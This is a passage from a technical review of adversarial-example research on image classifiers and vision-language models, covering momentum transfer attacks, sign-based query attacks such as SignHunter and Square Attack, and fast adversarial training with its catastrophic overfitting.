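The experiments may instead have divided each gradient by its average absolute entry, as the MI-FGSM code in Torchattacks does. This makes no difference to MI-FGSM, because multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves the signs of m unchanged. In Tao's algorithm, it would make the first step large enough to matter. If the gradient entries followed a normal distribution, about 57% of pixels would start with |m| below 1 and move in proportion to m, while the rest would take full sign steps. The first step would then be a scaled gradient with its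 largest entries clipped, much like a step from the mappings that keep gradient size.

Even this version doesn't match the supplement's test of γ. Because d·|m| can't exceed 1, no step can be longer than α, so a ten-step attack with γ = 0.25 and ε = 16 could change a pixel by at most 4. But the supplement plots results for γ from 0.25 to 10, and its axes imply root-mean-square changes of roughly 13.5 to 15.6 throughout. The paper's printed clipping formula could produce larger changes, but only by multiplying the pixel value itself by 1/√d, which would brighten pixels regardless of the gradient. That formula is probably a misprint, and the experiments probably used a different algorithm from the printed one.

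The published results can't show that decay causes the improvement, because the new attack also restores some of the gradient's size and uses a multiplier two to four times as large as MI-FGSM's, as well as letting some steps shrink. The tables lack two controls that would help: MI-FGSM with the larger multiplier, and momentum ascent with d fixed at 1 and a workable normalisation.

In the supplement, transfer success rises with the multiplier γ and levels off once γ exceeds about 2. The text gives the plateau as about 47%, but the plot's axis runs only from 36% to 42%, which fits the 41.3% in the main results better. Ordinary MI-FGSM reached 36.3% on the same pair of networks, so much of the five-point gain could depend on choosing a large enough γ.

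### The convergence theorem

Tao and colleagues prove that after T steps, the surrogate's loss at the average of the images along the attack's path is within O(1/√T) of the highest loss in the allowed region. If this bound were exact, making the gap ten times smaller would take 100 times as many steps. They assume the loss is concave, which rules out local peaks below the global one. They also use step sizes that fall as γ/√t and a momentum weight that shrinks towards zero.

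They call the concavity assumption mild because the allowed region is small and a successful attack raises the loss. But a loss can rise without being concave. For a two-class linear classifier, cross-entropy is convex in the image, which is why the real loss rose faster than the linearised loss in the earlier example.

The experiments also depart from the theorem by using a constant α and testing the last image instead of the average. The bound's constant grows with the number of pixels, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a ten-step attack on a photograph. The theorem also doesn't show that the pixel factors need to decay. If every |m| stays below 1, the theorem describes ordinary momentum ascent with a shrinking α. The proof uses the starting value d = 1 to bound the length of each step, so that value isn't just a slip in the pseudocode.

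### Results on classifiers and vision-language models

Tao and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images by adding it to MI-FGSM and two stronger attacks, MEF and OPS. MEF averages gradients from points near the current image, and OPS averages them over random image transformations and perturbations. The table gives the average success rate on six victim models for each surrogate, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps.

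| Attack | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, new steps | VGG-16, original | VGG-16, new steps | ViT-B/16, original | ViT-B/16, new steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 35.2% | 39.4% | 47.5% | 49.0% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| MEF | 85.9% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.2% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| OPS | 95.6% | 96.5% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 96.4% |

The average gain from the new steps is at most 4.6 points, much smaller than that from momentum or averaging many gradients. The new steps can also reduce success. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they lowered MEF's success on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 65.3% to 58.7%. Across eight defended or adversarially trained victims, they raised MI-FGSM's average success only from 29.3% to 30.5%.

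Gains were more consistent on models that match images with captions. Tao and colleagues attacked ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP, and counted how often the model no longer ranked the correct match first. With the strongest baseline, SA-AET, average transfer success in image-to-text retrieval on the Flickr30K dataset rose from 55.7% to 60.2%. Success rose for all 12 surrogate–victim pairs, by up to 8.2 points.

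The ε/T rule can't explain these gains, because the attacks took ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. But SA-AET uses PGD without momentum, so if the replacement was the momentum version of Tao's method, some of the improvement may come from adding momentum.

The method also helped in some white-box attacks on models that answer questions about images. On PrismVLM, it lowered accuracy by 34.1 points, compared with 30.9 for MI-FGSM. On LLaVA-1.5, the two attacks tied at 26.4 points when the model received only the question, and the new method led by 1.8 points when the model also received text extracted from the image. These improvements on the known model may account for part of the gain in transfer.

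### Shorter steps after a sign change

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, measured how far pixels move under the ε/T rule. They ran five momentum-based attacks for ten steps with ε = 16, and each attack changed pixel values by an average of between 10 and 11. For the two attacks they examined further, more than 95% of pixel values kept changing until the end, so they attributed the shortfall from 16 to changes of sign. Under the ε/T rule, few pixels could have stopped anyway, since none can reach its limit before the last step.

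They also report that more than half of the signs were still changing at the end. That rate can't have applied throughout the attack. An average change of 10 allows about two contrary steps per pixel, which can produce at most four sign changes in the nine transitions between steps, fewer than half.

Their remedy, the decay indicator, multiplies a pixel's step size by a constant η between 0 and 1 whenever the sign of its momentum changes. With η = 0.5 and alternating signs, the pixel's total change goes from 1.6 to 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0, and settles near 1.07. With fixed steps, it would alternate between 1.6 and 0. Leplat and colleagues propose a similar method that reduces the step size only after two sign changes in a row.

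The indicator helps if repeated sign changes mean that the pixel is near its best value, but it makes the shortfall worse if a sign change is only a brief disturbance. For example, if η is 0.9 and the momentum is positive at every step except the fifth, the pixel ends at 11.4, compared with 12.8 with fixed steps.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Zhu's complete attack averaged a 68.0% success rate on six victim models, against 56.0% for Admix, which mixes in other images, and 46.9% for VTMI, which adjusts the gradient using nearby points. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the decay indicator, because the attack also changes the gradient itself. At each step, it averages the gradients at 20 points sampled around the current image. It then blends this average with the current gradient, giving the average more weight when the two point in different directions.

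Distance also doesn't fully explain how well the five attacks in Zhu's first test transfer. MI-FGSM and VTMI both changed pixels by an average of 10 to 11, but in Wang's benchmark VTMI had an average success rate of 48.8% on the victim models, compared with 33.1% for MI-FGSM. Using gradients from nearby points, as VTMI does, seems to improve transfer without a larger total change.

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* that momentum attacks tend to climb narrow peaks in the surrogate's loss, which other networks may not share, while broader peaks transfer better. Their attack keeps α = ε/T but averages gradients from several nearby points at each step. It chooses each point by moving every pixel of the current image a random distance in the direction given by the sign of the previous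 sampled gradient.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also looks for broad peaks and treats sign changes between steps as another problem to correct. If narrow peaks are the main obstacle to transfer, a better step schedule will help only when it leads the attack to a broader peak.

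## Query experiments that recover only the signs

An attacker who can send images to the victim model and see its outputs can estimate its gradient without a surrogate. Each image sent is a query, and a good attack needs few of them. In the score-based setting, the model returns a probability for every class, which the attacker can use to compute the loss. In the label-only setting, it returns only the top class.

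With scores, the attacker can measure the slope of the loss along any direction v, using a small h:

v·g ≈ ( L(x + hv) − L(x) ) / h

An attacker can recover the whole gradient g by changing one of the n pixel values at a time, which takes n + 1 queries, or 268,204 queries for Inception v3. But the best step under an ℓ∞ limit depends only on the signs of g, so the attacker can instead search the 2ⁿ vectors of +1 and −1 for one that raises the loss enough.

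### Flipping groups of signs

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly presented a search of this kind, called SignHunter, in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019). The conference version is *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (2020).

SignHunter starts with any vector of signs, such as all +1, and adds ε times that vector to the image. It first flips all the signs together, then those of the first half of the values, then the second half, then each quarter in turn, and so on down to single values. After each flip it queries the model and undoes the flip if the loss is below the best so far. Here is the full search for g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1), ε = 0.1 and an exactly linear loss.

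| Signs flipped | Vector tested | Change in loss | Flip kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (+, +, +, +) | 0.26 | – |
| All | (−, −, −, −) | −0.26 | No |
| First half | (−, −, +, +) | −0.14 | No |
| Second half | (+, +, −, −) | 0.14 | No |
| First value | (−, +, +, +) | −0.34 | No |
| Second value | (+, −, +, +) | 0.46 | Yes |
| Third value | (+, −, −, +) | 0.36 | No |
| Fourth value | (+, −, +, −) | 0.44 | No |

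The search finds the right signs in eight queries, whereas changing one value at a time would have found the whole gradient, including the sizes, in five. In general, SignHunter needs about 2n queries to be certain of every sign, so giving up the sizes doesn't in itself save queries. Flipping a single sign changes a linear loss by 2ε|gᵢ|, so the same query reveals both the sign and the size of gᵢ.

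Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly motivate their approach with a lower bound of n/log₂(n + 1) queries to recover n signs, about 14,900 for Inception v3. That bound applies when each query returns the number of correct signs. A loss query instead returns a sum weighted by gradient size, and converting that sum into a count works badly. In one of their tests, with 80 values and only two gradient sizes, a search based on the converted counts still had four signs wrong after 51 queries.

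SignHunter saves queries by stopping as soon as the model misclassifies the image. The sum of a group's gradient entries, each multiplied by its current sign, determines whether flipping the whole group succeeds, so large entries outweigh small ones. In the example, flipping the first half fails because the 3 outweighs the −1. Group flips therefore tend to determine the signs of the large entries first, so the search depends on the entries' magnitudes even though it never estimates them.

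### Which signs matter most

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested how many correct signs an attack needs by running FGSM with a chosen share of the signs correct and the rest random. They chose which signs to make correct either by the magnitude of their gradient entries or at random. With the signs of the largest 30% of entries correct, the attack fooled undefended MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on about 70% of images. The limits on the change to each pixel were fairly generous, at 0.3, 12/255 and 0.05 respectively.

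Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 65% of all the signs were correct. The same would be true if the 30% had been picked at random, but the effect on the loss would be quite different. The random signs cancel on average, which leaves an expected linearised gain of ε times the sum of |gᵢ| over the known signs. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, the largest 30% would supply 58% of the possible gain, and a random 30% would supply 30%. In the four-value example, knowing only the first sign gives an average gain of 0.3 out of a possible 0.46, while knowing only the last gives 0.01. (These are direct calculations, not measurements from the paper.)

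The size of a gradient entry is therefore useful even under an ℓ∞ limit, because it shows which signs are worth finding. An attacker limited to queries doesn't know in advance where the largest entries are, so the 70% figure overstates what 30% of the signs would achieve in practice. Which signs the attacker finds also matters less when the entries are similar in size, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the sizes were fairly concentrated in most images.

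### What the query counts measure

They then compared SignHunter with three attacks that estimate real-valued gradients, allowing 10,000 queries per image. NES averages slopes along random directions. Bandits adds information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels, and ZO-signSGD takes the sign of an estimated gradient. The table gives success rates on undefended models, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

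| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 100% (11) | 93% (121) | 98% (579) |
| ZO-signSGD | 37% (157) | 63% (161) | 77% (1,055) |
| NES | 37% (235) | 63% (313) | 74% (1,536) |
| Bandits | 32% (328) | 5% (432) | 93% (1,010) |

With eleven queries, the attack can flip the signs across the whole image, its halves, its quarters and a few of its eighths, so the smallest groups it tested on MNIST still contained about 98 pixels. On ImageNet, 579 queries reach groups of about 524 values. The attack can't have identified most of the individual signs by then. Its success is stronger evidence that coarse patterns of full-sized changes easily fool undefended networks than that the attack recovers sign(g) well.

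The rival attacks' results on CIFAR-10 also look too weak. Bandits fooled an undefended model on only 5% of images at ε = 12/255. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) reported that the same attack succeeded 38.6% of the time against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255, which should be much harder. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had tuned the rivals on a synthetic loss function, and those settings may not have suited real networks. This casts doubt on their main claim that SignHunter fails 3.8 times less often and uses 2.5 times fewer queries, since those figures are averages over all datasets and both norms. The ImageNet comparison is safer, because Moon and colleagues found almost the same performance for Bandits there, a 94.9% success rate with 1,030 queries.

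Under an ℓ2 limit on ImageNet, SignHunter succeeded on 77% of images and Bandits on 89%. SignHunter moved every pixel by the same amount even under this limit, which is not the best way to use it.

### Estimating a gradient and keeping its signs

*signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces ZO-signSGD, which is "zeroth-order" because it uses only values of the loss. At each iteration, the method measures the slope along q random directions, multiplies each direction by its slope, averages the results into a gradient estimate, and takes a sign step. Liu and colleagues expect the sign function to help because it stops a few badly wrong entries in the estimate from dominating the step. They prove that the method needs about √n times as many iterations as sign descent with exact gradients. Unless q is large, it may also end only near a stationary point, where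 the gradient is zero.

They attacked one image from each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using ten queries per iteration.

| Method | Uses the sign | Iterations, MNIST | Iterations, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | Yes | 103 | 250 | 0.208 |
| ZO-SGD | No | 184 | 302 | 0.177 |
| ZO-NES | Yes | 227 | 363 | 0.235 |

ZO-signSGD reached its first success soonest, but this doesn't isolate the benefit of taking the sign. All the methods used the same step-size multiplier, a problem also present in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of sign and raw-gradient steps. ZO-NES also takes signs, and it was slower than the raw-gradient version on both datasets. It estimates the gradient from five pairs of queries on opposite sides of the image, while ZO-signSGD uses nine directions from one point.

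Tuning also seems to matter here. In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), ZO-signSGD failed on 2.2% to 10.6% of images across three ImageNet models and needed 687 to 927 queries on average. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had measured a 23% failure rate on Inception v3 with the same ε and query limit.

### Searching the corners of the ℓ∞ box

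An ℓ∞ limit restricts changes to a box, and a full sign step ends at one of its corners, where every pixel has moved by exactly ε. Moon and colleagues found that PGD, when run to convergence against a robust CIFAR-10 model, also left most pixels at their limits. They therefore searched the corners directly, without estimating a gradient.

Moon and colleagues' attack starts with every pixel lowered by ε and measures the gain in loss from raising large blocks, 32 by 32 pixels on ImageNet. It raises the blocks that help, lowers any that no longer do, and splits each block into four for the next round. To save queries, it keeps a list of earlier gains and re-measures only the most promising block. This shortcut is exact only if a block's gain never grows as other blocks are raised. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel logistic model that violates this condition, where raising the second pixel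 adds 0.57 to the loss before the first is raised and 1.43 afterwards. On Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, the attack still succeeded on 98.5% of images with an average of 722 queries, close to SignHunter's 98% and 579.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) replaced the systematic search with random guesses. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel of each stripe by ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets the change to each channel within it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the result if this reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. On ImageNet models, SignHunter needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries as Square Attack, which also needed the fewest of the four attacks in the 2022 comparison.

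Square Attack is not designed to recover the signs of g. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns. Square Attack's lead suggests that guessing well which corners to try helps more than searching methodically for the gradient's signs.

### Comparison with attacks that have the gradient

Exact gradients help most when the limit is tight. Moon and colleagues ran 20 steps of white-box PGD on Inception v3 alongside their own attack and NES.

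| ε | White-box PGD | Corner search | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 81.3% | 48.2% |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 95.9% | 74.8% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 80.3% |

With a large ε, a coarse pattern is often enough, but at ε = 0.01 the corner search fell 18 points behind PGD. It averaged 2,141 queries per success, compared with PGD's 20 gradient computations.

Query attacks perform closer to PGD on adversarially trained models. The corner search fooled a CIFAR-10 model on 48.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for 20-step PGD. On the secret CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, SignHunter reduced accuracy to 47.16% with up to 5,000 queries, while PGD reduced it to 45.71% with 200 gradient computations.

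These results don't show that signs are better than full gradients for an attacker who has both. PGD under an ℓ∞ limit also takes sign steps, so a query attack that beats it has found a better corner of the ℓ∞ ball, not a better mapping. Similarly, in Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's comparison under an ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, FGSM had every gradient sign correct but failed on 32% of images, while SignHunter failed on 21%. SignHunter tests full-sized changes on the actual loss, including its curvature, and can revise its choices, whereas FGSM uses only the signs at the original image.

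A fair test of the mapping would give the sign and raw versions of an attack the same estimated gradients and number of queries, and tune the step size separately for each. Liu and colleagues came closest, but they used the same multiplier for both versions. The white-box comparisons of sign PGD and RGD remain more relevant for an attacker with exact gradients.

### Attacks that see only the label

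Without scores, the attacker can't compute the loss. One approach is to measure how far the image must move in a given direction before the label changes, then look for the direction with the shortest distance. Each measurement requires a binary search, which takes many queries.

*Sign-OPT* (2020) needs one query to learn whether a small change of direction helps. The attacker tilts the direction slightly and tests an image at the old distance along the new direction. If the model misclassifies it, the boundary is closer that way. The paper reports using 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks.

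The "sign" in Sign-OPT is the sign of a slope along a random direction, not of a pixel's gradient entry. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the attack as combining many such signs to rebuild a gradient direction. If the random directions have real-valued entries, the combined direction does too, and pixels can move by different amounts. Sign-OPT's success is therefore not evidence for the sign mapping. The Sign Flip Attack in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial* is closer to SignHunter because it randomly flips the signs of a few entries in an ℓ∞ perturbation.

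Recent attacks in the Sign-OPT line add gradients from surrogate models. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) derives how closely the one-query estimates should align with the true gradient, then improves them by including surrogate gradients among the directions tested. It reports better query efficiency than 11 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search for a direction and also offers a version that uses surrogate gradients. These attacks use signs because a label-only query provides only one bit, and they take real-valued gradients from a surrogate when they have one.

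## Experiments that train models on the examples

In adversarial training, the program attacks each batch of images, then holds the altered images, x + εG(g), fixed while it updates the weights to lower the loss on them. The weights adapt to the particular changes that G and ε produce. The training loss falls if the network learns to resist every change within the limit, which is the goal. It also falls if the weights shift so that εG(g) is no longer harmful but other changes of the same size still are. This second outcome is much more likely with a one-step attack than with a multi-step attack.

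### Catastrophic overfitting

Partway through training on one-step sign attacks, accuracy under multi-step PGD suddenly collapses, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) measured the collapse on CIFAR-10. In one run, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training images). In a repeat with finer measurements, the fall took 75 batches. Around the same time, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the direction of the FGSM attack used in training and that of PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. FGSM had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

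*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the result as gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points towards a useful attack. FGSM can then step over a peak in the loss that PGD would find by taking shorter steps.

Wong and colleagues showed that the starting point and step size can determine whether the collapse happens. They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

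| Starting point of the training attack | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Change left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Training with seven PGD steps reached a robust accuracy of 50.69%, but took 69 minutes instead of 12. Stopping the two failed runs before they collapsed gave robust accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38%, with clean accuracies of only about 71%.

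With α = 16/255, or 2ε, clipping leaves every pixel's perturbation at +ε or −ε, wherever it started. Training still collapses even though the attack computes its gradient at a random point, so randomizing that point isn't enough to prevent the collapse. Wong and colleagues suggest that training needs examples from the whole allowed region, including its interior. Neither failed setting provides them.

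A random start also has limits. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) found that it raised the largest workable ε only from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was back at 0% by 10/255. Wong's choice of 8/255 falls in the narrow range where training works only with the random start.

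### Gradients that change within the allowed region

Andriushchenko and Flammarion blame the linearised loss, which becomes inaccurate when the gradient changes direction within the allowed region. They argue that a random start helps by making the total change smaller, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

If a pixel's gradient sign doesn't depend on its random start, the calculated root-mean-square change is 0.82ε for α = ε, 0.89ε for α = 1.25ε, and the full ε for α = 2ε. This fits Wong's table, where longer changes make better training examples up to a point, and then training collapses.

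Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises changes in the gradient directly. *SORA* (2026), a later paper on fast training, gives the penalty as

λ · [1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))]

where η is random noise within the limit, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and λ is 0.2. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way and λ when they are perpendicular. To reduce it, training has to differentiate a gradient, which takes a second round of backpropagation and makes training two to three times slower.

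De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, proposed a cheaper alternative called N-FGSM. It treats the noise as data augmentation, meaning random variation added to the training images, instead of as part of the attack:

x' = x + η + α·sign(g(x + η))

N-FGSM can add noise η larger than ε, and it doesn't clip the result back to the ε limit. With noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, the root-mean-square change is 1.53ε, which is 53% longer than an FGSM step. Yet N-FGSM works at values of ε where FGSM with an ordinary random start suffers catastrophic overfitting, so making the change shorter can't be the only way to prevent it.

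Local linearity may still be the right explanation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that training with noisy images made the gradients at nearby points more similar, which is the property GradAlign enforces. Three other kinds of augmentation, which blend images or remove parts of them, did not have this effect. If local linearity is the explanation, training with noise makes the network itself less sensitive to small random changes, so one-step attacks remain accurate over longer distances.

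### Tiny gradient entries

In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) blame the sign function's jump at zero. With ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, if a weight update changes a pixel's gradient entry from 0.00001 to −0.00001, the FGSM change to that pixel flips from 8 to −8. Robust networks tend to have sparse input gradients, so later in training more pixels have entries close enough to zero to flip.

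They support this with a derivation that treats the attack as a function of the weights. The derivative of the sign function is infinite at zero, so they conclude that the weights can receive a huge update near an optimum. The derivation is doubtful because ordinary FGSM training holds the attacked images fixed during the update and so never uses that derivative. The simpler point about flipping signs doesn't depend on the derivation.

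Golgooni and colleagues also measured a jump in the weights and in the FGSM changes at the epoch of the collapse. When they ignored the smallest 35% of gradient entries, the jump in the FGSM changes disappeared. A collapse with any other cause would also change the gradients, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the jumps or the collapse came first.

ZeroGrad, their remedy, removes the small entries before taking the sign:

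G(g)ᵢ = sign(gᵢ) if |gᵢ| ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

The threshold t is the q-quantile of the absolute entries, computed separately for each image. With q = 0.5, g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) maps to (1, −1, 0, 0). The printed algorithm compares gᵢ instead of |gᵢ| with the threshold, presumably by mistake, since this would remove every negative entry. Removing small entries weakens the attack only slightly. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the smallest 35% contribute only about 10% of the possible linearised gain.

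A second method, MultiGrad, computes gradients from three random starts and changes only the pixels whose gradient signs agree in all three. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start, α = 1.25ε | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| ZeroGrad | 47.55% | 25.08% |
| MultiGrad | 47.85% | 25.31% |
| GradAlign | 47.58% | 24.52% |
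| 10-step PGD | 50.04% | 26.79% |

On CIFAR-100, lowering α from 1.25ε to ε was enough to fix the random-start method, which then reached 23.78%. Much of ZeroGrad's advantage on this dataset therefore comes from avoiding too large a step size.

ZeroGrad's success doesn't show that the small entries cause the collapse. The method starts at a random point and uses α = 2ε, so the pixels it moves end at their limits, while the other 35% keep their random starting values. This puts noise back into the examples and reduces the root-mean-square change to 0.88ε, almost the same as in Wong's successful setting. Zeroing a random 35% of the entries instead would test whether the size of the zeroed entries matters.

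Golgooni and colleagues doubt that every small entry is fragile and note that removing all of them may sacrifice some robustness, which is why they tried MultiGrad. The value of q also has to suit the dataset, the network and ε.

### Gradient concentration and norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, avoid both noise and zeroing. They link the collapse to gradients in which a few pixels dominate, and measure this with a participation ratio:

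PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

This ratio is roughly the number of pixels that contribute substantially to the gradient. It is 4 for a gradient with four equal non-zero entries, 1 for a gradient with a single non-zero entry, and 4.6²/10.26, or about 2.06, for g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1). Dividing the ratio by the number of pixels gives the square of Cheng and colleagues' cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and its sign, so a low ratio means a large angle.

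They hypothesize that training collapses when such concentrated gradients are combined with an ℓ∞ limit. The ratio dropped sharply as the collapse began, but gradient masking could produce the same drop.

They replace the sign with the general-p step from the one-step derivation, which lies between the normalised gradient at p = 2 and the sign at p = ∞. The table shows this step for the same g and ε = 0.1.

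| p | Step | Cosine with g |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016, 0.003) | 1 |
| 4 | (0.093, −0.065, 0.051, 0.030) | 0.91 |
| 32 | (0.099, −0.095, 0.093, 0.088) | 0.74 |
| ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.72 |

No fixed value of p worked in every case. On CIFAR-10, training remained stable up to a value somewhere between 16 and 32, but on CIFAR-100 it failed at 16 and above. Training was stable with p set to 2 or 4, but robust accuracy was only 20% to 40%.

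Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose p separately for each image. A setting β, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, says what fraction of the angle θ to remove:

q = 1 + [cos((1 − β)θ)/cos θ − 1]/ΔH, with p = q/(q − 1)

Here q is the exponent of the dual norm, not ZeroGrad's quantile. ΔH is a second measure of how uneven the entries are, and it is zero when they are all equal. In the four-value example with β = 0.1, the target angle is 40 degrees, down from 44, and p is about 16.

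They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, using 50-step PGD with ten restarts and also AutoAttack.

| Training method | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 0.00% | 35.77% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 49.51% | 41.65% | 25.11% | 22.50% |
| Adaptive ℓp | 51.31% | 42.43% | 37.16% | 25.89% |

At 16/255, the adaptive method's lead over N-FGSM shrinks from 12 points under PGD to 3.4 under AutoAttack, so the PGD results exaggerate its advantage. The first row also lists zero accuracy under PGD but 35.77% under AutoAttack, which is unlikely for a single model because AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. The two columns probably come from different training runs.

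On ImageNet at 6/255, plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.08%, while the adaptive method reached 19.79% and N-FGSM 17.12%. At 2/255, no method collapsed, and plain FGSM reached 38.21%, slightly above the adaptive method's 37.94%.

A smaller p changes the length of the step as well as its direction, which complicates the explanation. The root-mean-square change across D pixel values can't exceed ε·D^(−1/p). For a CIFAR-10 image, this limit is 0.78ε at p = 32, 0.61ε at p = 16 and 0.13ε at p = 4. With ε = 8/255, the root-mean-square change at p = 32 is at most 6.2/255. This is close to the 6/255 at which Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM stops working. The networks differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that shorter steps could explain much of the stability.

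The observation that prompted the study has the same weakness. Training collapsed under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 but not under an ℓ2 limit of 32/255, and the sign step was about 14 times as long as the ℓ2 step when both are measured in ℓ2 length. The right control in both cases would be a sign step shortened to the ℓ2 length of each ℓp step.

### The methods under one training protocol

Comparisons across these papers are unreliable because the networks, schedules and attacks differ. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods on the same architectures with the same settings. Mehouachi and Jabari later ran their own method under the same protocol. The table gives averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255.

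| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 0.95 |
| ZeroGrad | 75.85% | 45.94% | 0.96 |
| Adaptive ℓp | 82.18% | 46.77% | 1.02 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 2.81 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 3.48 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 3.52 |

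FGSM's 37.28% comes from a version of the network saved before the collapse, because for every method Pan and Yao kept the version that did best under PGD on held-out images.

N-FGSM matches GradAlign and takes about a third as long. It also does as well as the two methods that alter the mapping, although it keeps the ordinary sign function. Several one-step methods beat standard PGD training, but none of the benchmark's methods beats the version of PGD training that averages its weights over time.

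Shortening the step separately for each image worked poorly. SSAT tries several fractions of the FGSM step and trains the network on the example made with the smallest fraction that fools it. The trained network's accuracy was 84.80% on clean images but only 38.33% under AutoAttack, perhaps because the smallest successful changes make weak training examples.

Mehouachi and Jabari ran the most informative test of the mapping. They added a noisy start and a penalty that keeps the network's outputs similar before and after the attack to their ℓp step, then trained the same recipe with the sign step. The ℓp version reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none of its three runs collapsed. The sign version collapsed in one of three runs and averaged 49.34% in the other two. When training stayed stable, the mapping made almost no difference to robust accuracy, although the ℓp version's clean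 accuracy was about 3 points higher.

One collapse in three runs is weak evidence that the ℓp step is more stable, and any difference in stability may again come from the step's length. These tests used β = 0.04, which for normally distributed gradient entries gives a p of about 37 and a root-mean-square change of at most 0.81ε. On CIFAR-100, the ℓp version without the additions also collapsed, late in training and at the same β.

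### Explanations that don't depend on the mapping

Pan looks for the cause in the weights instead of the attack. His training runs keep an exponential moving average of the weights, which changes slowly because each update contributes only 0.05%. The robustness of this average stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse.

Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. After the collapse, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value along this line, while the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back toward the average.

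Pan's result explains why training doesn't recover, but the flat direction still depends on the attack that defines the loss. The training loss stays flat along the line because the one-step attack finds no harmful changes there. A 10-step attack does find them, so a loss computed with that attack would rise along the same line.

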